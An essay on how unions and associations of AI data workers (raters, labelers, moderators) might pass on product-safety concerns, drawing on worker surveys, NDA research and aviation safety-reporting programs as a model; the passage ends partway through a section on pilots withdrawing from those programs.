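# Unions and other collective bodies of data workers as a voice for AI safety concerns

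## Data workers, who employs them, and the bodies that represent them

Data workers label training data, judge and correct the answers of AI models, and moderate content for AI and platform companies. Most work for outside firms or as freelancers, not for the company whose product they help build. Because they handle raw data and model output all day, they can see a system's faults before the public does. In several countries they have formed unions and associations, chiefly to improve their pay and conditions. These bodies might also pass warnings about AI products to people who can act on them, much as pilots' unions in the United States help airline crews report errors. Whether they can do so depends a good deal on who employs the workers and who their organizations can require to listen.

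### Four kinds of task

Labeling means attaching tags to data so that a model can learn from it. A labeler might receive a photograph of a street and draw a box around each pedestrian. A self-driving system learns to recognize pedestrians from many thousands of such boxes. Some newer tasks are done away from a desk. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) mentions Susana Opazo, a data worker in Chile who films her own housework so that developers can train robots on the footage.

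A rater judges, corrects or rewrites the answers of a search engine or AI model. For a Guardian article, the journalist Varsha Bansal interviewed ten people who had rated Google's products. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing*, by the sociologist Casilli (2025), reposts the article in full. One rater described receiving a prompt and two sample answers, choosing the answer that better fitted the guidelines, and scoring it for violations. She also had to decide whether an answer was true and whether it cited accurate sources. Another rater had 30 minutes for each task at first and later 15, for about 500 words of text. Google told the Guardian that ratings are one of many aggregated data points and do not directly affect its models. The first rater said she and her colleagues had no idea where their work went, so a rater who marks an answer as dangerous may never learn whether anyone acted on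 it.

Moderators check what users post against the platform's rules and leave it up or take it down, often within seconds. *How NDAs Became the AI Industry’s Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee, 2025) reports that a moderator reviews up to 1,000 videos a shift. Moderation is also AI work, because platforms train their automatic filters on moderators' decisions, as *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) explains.

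Some data workers also probe chatbots, which the industry often calls red-teaming. They try to get one to produce something it should refuse, such as instructions for violence or self-harm, and record where it fails.

One person may do several of these jobs under a title that mentions none of them. Rachael Sawyer, another of the raters in the article Casilli reposted, was recruited as a "writing analyst" and ended up moderating Gemini's violent and sexual output full time. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) reports that a content moderator at the outsourcing company Teleperformance in Kenya had a contract as a customer service representative. Such loose titles make it harder for an organization to define whom it represents.

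### From client to worker

The client is the AI or platform company that buys the data work, and the vendor is the outsourcing firm that employs or engages the workers. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva counted at least 30 suppliers of data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The count uses only public information and is probably too low. In Africa, Pidoux and colleagues found 17 major firms operating across 43 countries.

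The chain of companies between Google and its American raters is unusually well documented. Google buys rating work from GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reported that GlobalLogic hires some raters directly and others through staffing agencies.

The client sets the instructions, and the vendor turns them into daily tasks and supervises the pace of work. In December 2024, for example, Google told contractors working on Gemini that raters could no longer skip prompts outside their expertise, including health questions. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Pay also passes from the client through the vendor, and intermediaries keep part of it. Google pays GlobalLogic, which in 2025 paid its generalist raters starting at $16 an hour. Raters hired through agencies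 earned about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages after the agency's cut.

An agency or vendor can dismiss a single worker or let a short contract lapse. One moderator at Sama, a vendor whose clients have included Meta, had a contract renewed twice for a year, then for one week, then for three months, according to Tighanimine and colleagues. A client can end everyone's work at once by cancelling its contract with the vendor. Google did this in 2024 to Appen, which drew about 30 percent of its revenue from Google. A year earlier, Appen's US raters had organized and won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google gave efficiency as its reason, and the order of events does not prove that it had another. The dependence is one-sided, since Silva found that single clients accounted for between 14 and 48 percent of a vendor's revenue, while the clients spread their orders over many vendors. A vendor's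 manager who hears that a client's product is dangerous therefore has a commercial reason to keep quiet about it.

Google told Fraizer that Hitachi employs the GlobalLogic raters and is responsible for their working conditions. Under US law, a client that controls a vendor's workers closely enough can be a joint employer, which shares the duty to bargain with their union. Google has argued in court that it is not a joint employer. The raters appealed to both companies, addressing the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter* to two GlobalLogic executives and the head of Google Cloud.

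Crowdwork platforms offer tasks online to people whom they class as independent contractors rather than employees. They pay by the task, and often only if the client approves the result. They use software for much of the management. One such platform, Scale AI's Outlier, has 900,000 workers, according to Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026). A platform can end someone's work by closing their account. In March 2024 Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, closed thousands of accounts in African countries. A former data worker documented the closures for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project in which data workers study their own workplaces.

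*Where does AI come from?* (2025) argues that the difference between vendor and platform workers matters little, because outsourcing leaves both groups as outsiders with little bargaining power over the company at the top. That may be right for wages, but the difference matters considerably for collective organization, because bargaining law in the United States and many other countries covers employees and excludes independent contractors.

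### What a non-disclosure agreement does

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract to keep certain information secret. Clients have ordinary reasons to want one, such as protecting unreleased products and users' private data, and vendors pass the requirement on to their workers. Silva notes that Amazon screens the vendors in its cloud marketplace partly on whether their employees have signed NDAs.

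Few outsiders had read these NDAs until Tighanimine and colleagues helped five moderators use European data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Two of the five, both formerly at Sama, obtained their agreements. These classed business secrets, information about employees and anything related to the company's operations as confidential. They bound workers to secrecy for five years after leaving and let the company seek both damages and a court order against a worker. Sama had not given the two workers copies when it hired them, and the first copy that one of them received after the request was missing the page with clauses 4 to 11 of 17.

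Two agreements from one vendor are too few to represent the industry, but workers' lack of copies helps explain how an NDA can silence people beyond its terms. A worker who cannot check what an NDA forbids will tend to assume that it forbids everything. Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee quote a Kenyan labeler who believed he could tell his family nothing. When their organization, the labor rights group Equidem, sought interviews, 75 of 105 workers in Colombia and 68 of 110 in Kenya declined. Local organizers and union leaders blamed NDAs. Some workers may have had other reasons, but this explanation fits other accounts. For example, a worker who spoke to the news agency AFP (2025) about unpaid wages could not name the employer.

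Data workers also have trouble finding one another when they work from home on separate projects and believe that mentioning their project would be a breach of confidentiality. At the launch of Data Workers United, an international support network, in November 2026, one participant asked how to organize where no community of workers exists yet. A Venezuelan colleague advised starting by talking to others and collecting information.

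Warning about a product is in one respect harder than complaining about pay. Wages have little to do with trade secrets, whereas the text of an unreleased model's answer, or the guideline that allowed it, is close to what an NDA legitimately protects.

### Exit and voice

In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people can respond when an organization they deal with goes wrong. They can leave, which he called exit, or speak up to change it, which he called voice. Exit is often easier, but it gives the organization little information. If a rater quits over a dangerous chatbot answer, the client has a vacancy but no description of the answer.

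*The Two Faces of Unionism* (Freeman and Medoff, 1979) gave two reasons why so few workers speak up. The first is that many workplace conditions are public goods, so once someone has won better lighting or a safer machine, everyone benefits, including those who stayed silent. The second is that the employer can fire the person who complains. If a complaint has a one-in-ten chance of winning a change worth $200 to each of 100 workers, the group's expected gain is $2,000, but the complainer's is only $20, and the complainer alone risks the job. Each worker therefore does better to leave the complaint to someone else, and nobody makes it. A union spreads the risk by complaining on behalf of many workers or without naming any of them. Freeman and Medoff added that US law protects workers who act together from retaliation far better than it protects a worker who acts alone.

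Some evidence suggests that union voice works for ordinary grievances. *The Exit-Voice Tradeoff* reports that unionized workers quit less and attributes part of the difference to voice, while acknowledging that voice is hard to separate from everything else a union does. The model fits product safety less well. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, most of the people who would benefit from a correction are outside the workplace and pay no dues, so pooling the members' interests leaves theirs out.

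Hirschman offers a partial answer. In a later essay, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1974), he argued that people sometimes find acting for the public good rewarding in itself, so safety problems and health hazards are more likely than poor taste or ugly design to make customers speak up instead of leaving. Many data workers do seem to have concerns of that kind. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a survey of 160 data workers in the United States by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, found that 74 percent worried about AI's part in spreading disinformation. However, workers can report a worry in a survey without having to act on it, and a union helped run this one.

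Political scientists also dispute whether voice has any force without a credible threat to leave. Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously* describes formal models in which a government listens only to people who can leave easily and whom it needs to keep. Schoppa objects that people who cannot leave also gain power, because they have every reason to organize, and places the weak position between these two. Many data workers seem close to this position, because they come and go often enough to drain an organizing effort and the client can easily replace them. The labor relations scholar David Lewin criticizes Freeman and Medoff more bluntly for dwelling on voice and neglecting power. An employer can hear a complaint and do nothing, so it matters what a workers' organization can legally demand.

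### Kinds of collective body

The details differ by country, but the distinction between registering a union and recognizing it is fairly stable. A registered union is on the state's official list. Registration typically lets it recruit, hold funds and act for its members in its own name, but does not by itself oblige any employer to negotiate. For that, the union needs recognition, which means that an employer accepts, voluntarily or because the law requires it, that the union bargains for a group of workers. In Kenya, an employer must recognize a union once it represents a simple majority of the employees eligible to join. In the United States, a union that a majority has chosen can require the employer to bargain in good faith over wages, hours and other conditions, though not to agree to anything. A union can have members, and even strike, without recognition. In January 2026, workers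 at Covalen, a vendor to Meta in Dublin, struck partly to demand it.

A workers' association is looser than a union and can admit freelancers, whom collective bargaining law often excludes. It can publish, petition and support lawsuits, but a company may decline to meet it. AFP reported that Kenya's Data Labelers Association is pressing for a code of conduct with equitable pay, breaks and psychological support. The association has to rely on persuasion and the courts to get it.

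A works council is a committee that all the employees of a workplace elect, whether or not they belong to a union. Under German law, the employer must inform and consult the council, and needs its agreement on listed matters such as work schedules and the use of monitoring technology. The council cannot legally call a strike. In Germany, employees have set up works councils at TikTok and at the vendors Majorel and Telus.

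An international union federation, such as UNI Global Union, has unions as its members. It can coordinate campaigns across borders and sign agreements with willing multinational companies, but no general law obliges an employer to bargain with it. Content moderators' unions from nine countries formed a global alliance in April 2025, which also depends on putting pressure on companies and getting their consent.

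If any of these bodies has a legal right to an answer, it is normally only from the employer, which for most data workers is the vendor. A moderators' union that won recognition could get the vendor to negotiate over shifts and counseling, but the client's engineers, who could change the model, would not have to reply to it.

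## What counts as a safety concern

Data workers can raise two kinds of safety concern. A working-conditions concern is about harm to the workers themselves, such as trauma, low pay or long hours. A product-safety concern is that an AI system, or the way a company builds it, may harm its users or the public. A vendor can often settle a working-conditions concern itself, but a product-safety concern usually has to reach the client or a regulator with power over the client. US labor law also protects workers more clearly when they act together over their own conditions than when they act over a product.

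Some of the facts that data workers report concern only working conditions or only safety, though many concern both. Late wages hurt the worker but give a regulator no information about the model. Smith (2025) describes the opposite situation. Four contract workers who reviewed people's conversations with Meta's chatbots said that unredacted personal data, including real names, phone numbers and email addresses, was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other clients. Reading a stranger's phone number does a reviewer little harm, but the stranger has good reason to object.

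### Too little time to check an answer

Many raters are supposed to finish each task within a set number of minutes, called the "average estimated time". One rater at the vendor Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they had five minutes to check a YouTube video that could run for three hours. A rater who took ten minutes would still be paid for five. Raters can either work unpaid or approve a video without watching most of it, so the time limit is a safety concern as well as a pay grievance.

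Rating mistakes are more serious when the answer is medical. In 2023, Google's training documents instructed raters of Bard, later renamed Gemini, to judge the chatbot's dosage recommendations for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. According to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, the guidelines let raters grade some answers from memory or a quick web search, without a "rigorous fact check". The same year, a rater at the vendor Appen warned the US Congress about such time pressure. Google usually replies that it uses ratings only in aggregate. Aggregation does cancel out one person's mistake, but it works less well when every rater is short of time, because they will all tend to approve the answer that merely sounds right.

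Time limits also affect people who test models by trying to make them misbehave. A former worker on the Outlier platform described two-hour tasks that paid nothing unless the tester got the model to "break" in time. This way of paying people is harsh, and it probably also pushes testers toward attacks they already know will work. If so, the client learns little about weaknesses that take patience to find.

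### What 160 data workers reported

The Telus and Outlier accounts come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 American data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, a group that campaigns on economic fairness in the tech industry. They ran the survey between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 respondents over Zoom for about an hour each. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on the major social media platforms and shared it through workers' networks. Respondents named 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize, though a tenth would not say who employed them.

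Of these workers, 69 percent had to meet estimated times, and more than half of that group, or more than a third of all respondents, said the times were often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60 percent skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally because they lacked time, and 33 percent did so frequently every week.

The study reports that 87 percent of respondents "regularly" receive tasks for which they lack adequate training. "Regularly" is too strong, because the 87 percent seems to be everyone who did not answer "never". Twenty percent said this happened several times a day, 26 percent several times a week and 37 percent at least once a month, while 13 percent said it never happened. The 46 percent who received such tasks several times a week or more is a better measure of a routine problem, and it is still high.

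Besides the 74 percent who worried about disinformation, 60 percent worried about job displacement, 54 percent about surveillance and 47 percent about the use of AI to suppress free speech. These worries are about AI in general, and a regulator could do little with them. An account of a single wrong answer, with the prompt and the date, would be more useful.

A sample that a union recruits can show that a problem exists and how it comes about. With 28 vendors in the survey, the complaints about time and training are unlikely to reflect just one bad employer. But the sample cannot be used to estimate how common the problems are among data workers as a whole. People with a grievance, or with friends in the union, are more likely to see such a questionnaire and to finish it, and nobody knows how many others ignored it. Even a random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage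 points either way. Both organizations also campaign on the issues they asked about. The union's president, Parul Koul, used the press release, *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), to call on data workers to join. The campaigning may have influenced which questions the organizations asked and which results they presented first, though it is no reason to disbelieve the respondents.

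WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a European team that recruited differently, by posting a short survey as a microtask on several platforms. More than 5,000 workers completed it. This method misses people whom vendors employ directly, but it does not depend on union contacts and could show how common product-safety concerns are.

The AWU-CWA and TechEquity study ends with seven demands about working conditions, covering pay, performance metrics, training, promotion, mental health care, transparency and the client's liability as an employer. Better training would also improve the ratings, and the transparency demand includes a right to speak publicly about concerns without fear of breaching an NDA. But none of the demands would require Google or any other client to receive and answer reports of dangerous model behavior. The union had gathered evidence of faults in the product, but used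 it mainly to argue for better jobs.

### Trauma from violent footage

Trauma is the most obvious concern about working conditions. Kenyan labelers told AFP that they had to zoom in on the wounds of dead people and outline them, work that helps a model learn to write autopsy reports. The Indian research institute Aapti Institute and the German development agency GIZ (2026) treat mental trauma as an occupational hazard of data work. In the American survey, 62 percent said their employer offered no mental health support, and 70 percent had received a consent form for sensitive content. Most workers said they could opt out or change projects, but 11 percent said they would lose the job if they refused to sign.

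Any union of data workers would raise moderators' distress as a concern, and a labor inspector should want to hear about it. A regulator concerned with the product would find it less relevant, unless the distress was causing moderators to miss content they should catch.

Official definitions draw this line differently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of 38 mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to certain harms. These include injury to people's health and breaches of labor rights, according to the wording reproduced by the research blog beSpacific. A labeler's trauma fits the definition even if the finished model works perfectly. *Exploitation and Poor Working Conditions for AI Data Annotators* (2025), an entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, classifies the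 distress of labelers in Kenya and Colombia as an incident. Another entry, *Meta's AI Smart Glasses Lead to Worker Harm and Privacy Violations* (2026), covers both kinds of concern. Software writes these classifications, and the OECD does not present them as its official view. The AI Incident Database, a separate public tracker, lists data annotators in Kenya among the people allegedly harmed in the making of OpenAI's models.

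A complaint listed in a tracker may still get little attention. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, examined both trackers and found that neither made incidents involving workers easy to retrieve. The AI Incident Database had no filter for them, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents by keyword, read the results and identified 57. That count covers harm from AI in workplaces generally and excludes the internal management of AI companies, so it does not measure harm to data workers. More importantly here, Ledford also found that both trackers rely on news reports, so a problem no journalist has written about is unlikely to appear in either.

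### A guideline that lets more through

In spring 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sent a waiver to the employees who help train its chatbot Grok, asking them to agree to work with sexual and violent material and warning that this might traumatize them. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, found that xAI had originally advised several teams to skip sexual material to avoid teaching Grok how to make it. By that summer the rule had changed. One person who worked on the image generator said that labeling AI-made nude images of people had become acceptable. The same person often saw users ask Grok to "undress" someone and estimated that it complied about 90 percent of the time. Some xAI workers told Business Insider that they had seen AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which harms whoever has to look at it and is also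 evidence of a serious failure in a product.

A union would ordinarily take up the waiver and the exposure, while a regulator would want to know about the rule change and the 90 percent estimate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days around the turn of the year, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations. Workers had seen the requests since the previous spring. Outsiders had noticed the problem too, and a post about it on X drew more than 27 million views in June, but they could not have known that xAI had changed its instructions to the people training the model.

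Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's questions. Musk has said that he knows of no naked images of minors made by Grok, that Grok refuses illegal requests, and that the company immediately fixes the bug when a hostile prompt gets around those refusals. Safety staff at X, Musk's social network and a sister company of xAI, had repeatedly warned management about sexual images. Two people told the Post that these staff had trouble working out which team at xAI to contact. A data worker would be unlikely to find this easier.

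Guidelines can become stricter too. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's policies allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the passage was a mistake and removed it. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* describes the tighter rules that contractors then reportedly used in training. At both companies, the instructions to data workers recorded what the client had decided to permit, which makes them much stronger evidence than a worker's impression that the model has got worse.

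### Answers outside the rater's expertise

Google's December 2024 change to the Gemini guidelines clearly affects working conditions, because raters who have to judge unfamiliar material may lose work for judging it badly. The old text told raters to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise", for instance in coding or math. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that the new text let them skip only if a large part of the information was missing or if the content was harmful and required a consent form. One contractor had thought skipping was meant to give the task to "someone better".

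Google answered that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content. A spokesperson added that accuracy need not suffer, since raters were to judge only the parts they understood, and pointed to a new benchmark for testing factual accuracy. This reply is reasonable but incomplete. Someone with no medical training can tell whether an answer about heart disease is readable, but whether the change was safe depends on what happened to the notes raters added about the parts they did not understand, which Google's statement did not cover.

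An example from the AWU-CWA and TechEquity study shows how hard these judgments are. A worker who evaluated AI answers for a GlobalLogic subcontractor reported that a model had suggested ginkgo, a herbal supplement, to control tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements. The worker called this "completely false". Yet a 2013 American Academy of Neurology guideline rated ginkgo extract as probably helpful for the condition. A specialist might have marked the answer as overconfident instead. The worker's broader worry, that people would treat themselves and see a doctor too late, is valid either way. But a rater without the right training can reject a defensible answer as easily as approve a dangerous one, so a union would need someone qualified to check such a report before passing it on.

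Some raters had an even weaker basis for their judgments. Andrew Lauzon, a union member who rated for GlobalLogic, said that raters who did not know something were told to ask Gemini instead of doing their own research. If Gemini is wrong about a fact, a rater who consults it may well confirm the mistake. Another GlobalLogic worker, in Texas, described getting almost no training while being required to reach 97 percent accuracy. Similar problems extend beyond Google's raters. WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI* mentions data workers with no medical experience whose clients asked them to review surgery videos.

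A union and a regulator would want much the same thing here. A union can ask for training, more time or the right to skip a task without penalty. These are ordinary demands about work, and each would also make the ratings more reliable. The union can make them without persuading the employer that the model is dangerous.

### Objection to a military use

A worker on Outlier expressed regret to AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the work would end up serving "warfare, the police state". Another, who used Amazon's Mechanical Turk and other platforms, had labeled satellite images and wondered what they were for. Both were concerned about how their work would be used, not about a malfunction. Such a worker may object to a model precisely because it can find vehicles in satellite images with great accuracy.

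The objection is a product-safety concern in the broad sense, since the system may harm people. But a regulator that checks whether products work safely would have little to do with it, because whether an army should have the system is a question for governments and legislatures. A union would not ordinarily raise it either, and its members may disagree about military work far more than about pay. The union could still bargain for a right to refuse such projects, which would turn a dispute about the product into one about working conditions. Workers could use that right only if the client disclosed what the data was for, which the worker with the satellite images did not know.

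## How pilot unions became trusted intermediaries in airline safety reporting

A pilot who descends too early or mishears an instruction learns something that could save another crew, but has good reason to keep it quiet. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the United States, can fine pilots or suspend the certificates they need to fly, and airlines can fire them. Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* traces schemes for reporting such incidents back to the early 1940s. They yielded less than hoped because many pilots hesitated to describe their mistakes to an authority that could punish them.

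Accidents are a poor substitute for these reports. Reynard, a lawyer and pilot who ran a national reporting system from 1980 to 1996, pointed out that accidents are rare, that the pilots often die in them, and that survivors who admit a mistake may face ruinous lawsuits. Near misses are far more common, and the crew can explain what happened, provided they believe that doing so will not end their careers.

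### A recipient that cannot punish

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too soon. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. The United pilots reported it through a new company program that took anonymous reports, according to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996). United warned its other pilots, and the FAA learned of the incident, but nobody had a dependable way to warn other airlines in time.

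In May 1975, the FAA set up a reporting program and promised to waive punishment for most people who reported promptly. Many in aviation distrusted the promise because the FAA also enforced the rules. The FAA then asked NASA, a research agency with no power over pilots or airlines, to collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976.

The form has a strip for the reporter's name and address. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that two analysts read each report within five working days and may phone the reporter with questions. They then return the strip, stamped with the date, so that the reporter has proof of filing and NASA no longer has the name. They also delete the names of other people and companies, add the more informative reports to a public database, and destroy the originals. When a report describes a hazard such as a faulty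 navigation aid, they send an alert to an organization that can fix it.

Reynard distinguished two kinds of protection for reporters. Use immunity bars the FAA from using the report as evidence against anyone. Transactional immunity waives the penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way. To get this waiver, a pilot must have broken the rule inadvertently, have no other violation in the past five years, and file within 10 days. The FAA can still record the violation. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards those reports to investigators with the reporter's name attached. Reynard thought a reporting system might work without the waiver but not without use immunity.

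In its first quarter, ASRS received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) counted replies to 108 of the alerts and found that someone was acting on 70 of them. ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives totals of more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. Reports that don't lead to an alert can still supply material for research and a monthly newsletter.

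These report volumes are good evidence that people in aviation trust the system, though some no doubt file mainly to get the waiver. They are weaker evidence that flying has become safer, and NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented. In 1996, NASA said it had processed 338,000 reports without violating any reporter's confidentiality.

The waiver binds the FAA, but the airline can still discipline a pilot. NASA also cannot order anyone to fix a problem. Once it has returned the strip and destroyed the report, it cannot contact the crew to arrange training.

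### A committee with a seat for the union

In 1994, American Airlines, its pilots' union and the FAA started the first Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which restrained the airline as well as the regulator. The FAA published general rules for such programs, Advisory Circular 120-66, in January 1997. The programs spread slowly at first. According to the FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*, only one airline's pilots were taking part when Sandia Laboratories studied the idea for a report published in May 2000.

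The current edition of the circular, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), contains a template for the memorandum of understanding that sets up each program. An airline executive and the manager of the local FAA office sign the memorandum, as does a union official if the employees' union takes part. The FAA does not accept memoranda that deviate from the circular, so their main terms vary little. Any party may withdraw at any time and for any reason, but people who have already reported keep their protection.

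The FAA has a similar program for its own technicians. Its signed agreement with their union, PASS (2013), includes terms that would help any reporter. Technicians may file during working hours, and reviewers may not exclude a report merely because the first description lacked detail.

An invented case shows how an airline program works. A controller clears a flight to climb to 11,000 feet. A radio call distracts the first officer, who sets the autopilot to 12,000. The captain does not notice, and the aircraft reaches 11,600 feet before the controller intervenes. That evening, both pilots file ASAP reports.

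The reports go to the airline's ASAP manager, usually a company employee, who logs them and sends them to an event review committee. The manager can remove the pilots' names first, but someone at the airline may still know who filed each report, whereas NASA does not keep the names. The pilots therefore depend on the rules on how the airline may use their reports, and on the union to notice if the airline breaks those rules.

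The committee consists of an airline manager, a union representative and an FAA inspector. They check whether they must exclude the report, interview the crew if necessary, and decide by consensus. Consensus means that each member finds the decision acceptable, even if they don't think it is the best one. If the inspector wants a simulator session and the union representative thinks a conversation is enough, they might settle on an hour with an instructor. The FAA warns the airline and the union not to overrule their representatives, because members need the authority to make decisions in order to compromise.

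If the members cannot agree on whether to accept a report of an apparent violation, the FAA inspector decides, so the union has no veto over the question that matters most to the pilot. Its influence probably comes more from reporting being voluntary. If the union tells pilots that the program is unsafe for them, or withdraws from it, the reports will stop.

In this case the committee accepts both reports, and the pilots complete their training. The FAA takes no action against them, and their personnel files do not mention the training. The airline is not allowed to use the reports or interviews to discipline them. But if it also learned of the overshoot from another source, such as air traffic control, it may still discipline them on that evidence.

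The committee might also notice that four other crews overshot on the same departure while reading a checklist. It could recommend moving the checklist to a quieter part of the climb. The airline may accept, modify or reject the recommendation, but the ASAP manager must record the reason if the airline does not carry it out.

Altitude errors are common in real programs too. The Air Charter Safety Foundation helps run ASAPs for business aviation. In its *ACSF ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026), altitude deviations and close encounters with other aircraft together make up about 32 percent of reports in each of three years. The foundation cautions that its data can be used to direct attention to the main risks, but not yet to measure how much those risks have changed.

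Reports never qualify if they involve one of the FAA's "Big Five" exclusions: criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol or intentional falsification. If the captain had been drinking, both the FAA and the airline could use the report against the captain. The committee also excludes reckless and intentional violations, apart from some deviations in an emergency. When it excludes a report for such a violation, the FAA may use basic facts from the report, such as the flight number and the apparent violation, to start its own investigation. A pilot who misunderstands the exclusions could therefore supply evidence for a case against themselves. The Air Line Pilots Association, ALPA (2025), has briefed its safety representatives on the Big Five, focusing on reports that involve alcohol.

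A program can also cover a contractor's employees only if the contract with the airline binds the contractor and its staff to the program's rules. Data workers at a vendor would probably need a similar clause in the vendor's contract with its client.

### The gatekeeper

Airlines can also detect errors that nobody reports. Through Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), an airline records speed, altitude and control settings on ordinary flights and searches the data for unsafe patterns. A recording may show that an approach was too fast, but usually only the crew can explain why. If any manager could identify the crew, though, pilots would see the recording as surveillance.

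The usual solution is a gatekeeper, normally a member of the pilots' union, who is the only person able to link a recording to a crew. In the altitude case, an analyst would see that an unidentified flight had climbed 600 feet too high. The gatekeeper would find out who was flying, phone them, and tell the analyst about the distraction and the wrong setting without naming them. ALPA's *Last training prepares pilots to lead safety committees and support safety programs* (2026) describes a course in which union pilots study these "crew contacts" and flight data analysis.

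The gatekeeper is closer to a trusted intermediary than the union is in ASAP, where the airline's own manager usually receives the reports. The gatekeeper keeps the pilot's name confidential and passes on the content. However, the gatekeeper deals with events that the airline can already see in its data. The airline still won't learn of a fault that leaves no trace in the recording unless someone reports it.

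### What federal auditors found

By January 2009, 73 airlines had Aviation Safety Action Programs. These operated under 172 memoranda with different employee groups, including 66 with pilots. That May, *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009), a report by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, called the program highly beneficial to airlines but a missed opportunity for national safety.

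The airlines kept the reports on their own computers. FAA inspectors sent headquarters a quarterly summary for each airline, but the summaries mostly counted reports without describing them. One airline received 310 reports in a quarter, and its summary listed three safety improvements but did not describe the other reports. The FAA could not tell from such summaries whether crews at several airlines were having the same trouble, a gap the TWA crash had exposed in 1974.

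The auditors also found that altitude deviations and checklist errors were reported quarter after quarter, and concluded that repeated reports of a problem meant an airline's program was ineffective. This does not quite follow, because crews will always make some altitude errors and will keep reporting them to a program they trust. A falling rate of errors would be better evidence of success, but would be hard to calculate from voluntary reports. The confidentiality rules also prevented the auditors from obtaining the airlines' reports.

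The FAA replied that NASA already received many ASAP reports, which made up at least 60 percent of the ASRS reports from airline employees. It also expected a new system for combining airlines' safety data to identify national trends by the end of 2010. The auditors answered that NASA did not receive every ASAP report and that the new system did not include every airline. The FAA agreed to build the national database the auditors wanted.

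The death of a contract mechanic in El Paso, Texas, in January 2006 had prompted the audit. He was killed while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. The pilots reported the accident to their airline's ASAP within a day, and the committee accepted the report. The FAA's member of the committee, who had once flown for the same airline, gave the airline and union representatives a copy of another inspector's confidential complaint about the decision. The pilots received letters of warning. Other mechanics involved in the accident also asked for ASAP protection, but a committee turned them down.

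The auditors wanted the FAA to exclude accidents from the program, since federal investigators examine them anyway. The FAA refused because employees might be more candid in an ASAP report than in an interview with an investigator. The auditors responded that professionals know they have a duty to be candid with investigators. The FAA's argument was stronger, since ASAP exists because people do not always do their duty when it could end their careers. The 2020 circular still does not list accidents among its exclusions.

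Another of the audit's findings is based on very few responses. In FAA surveys, the share of respondents who said that outsiders saw ASAP as an amnesty program fell from 50 percent in fiscal year 2005 (five of ten review committees) to 25 percent in 2007 (one of four). In the same surveys, four of ten committees reported in 2005 that airlines had failed to carry out at least one committee recommendation, as did four of twelve in 2006 and none of four in 2007. These samples are also tiny, but they show that a committee could reach agreement and still fail to get a change made.

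### Why pilots at four airlines withdrew

Between 2006 and 2008, pilots at Delta, American, Comair and US Airways left their airlines' safety reporting programs, in each case because of a dispute over what the airline could do to a pilot who had filed a report.

Delta's pilots left the reporting program in late 2006. Their union, ALPA, objected that the airline was ordering extra measures, such as check rides, for pilots who had reported. A check ride is a test of flying skill, often in a simulator. Delta managers told the auditors that the union wanted a "hands-off" policy and thought it wrong even to interview the pilots. ALPA said that many pilots saw any corrective action as punishment. An airline can hardly ignore a gap in a pilot's skills, but the pilots' fear had some basis too, because a pilot can fail a check ride.

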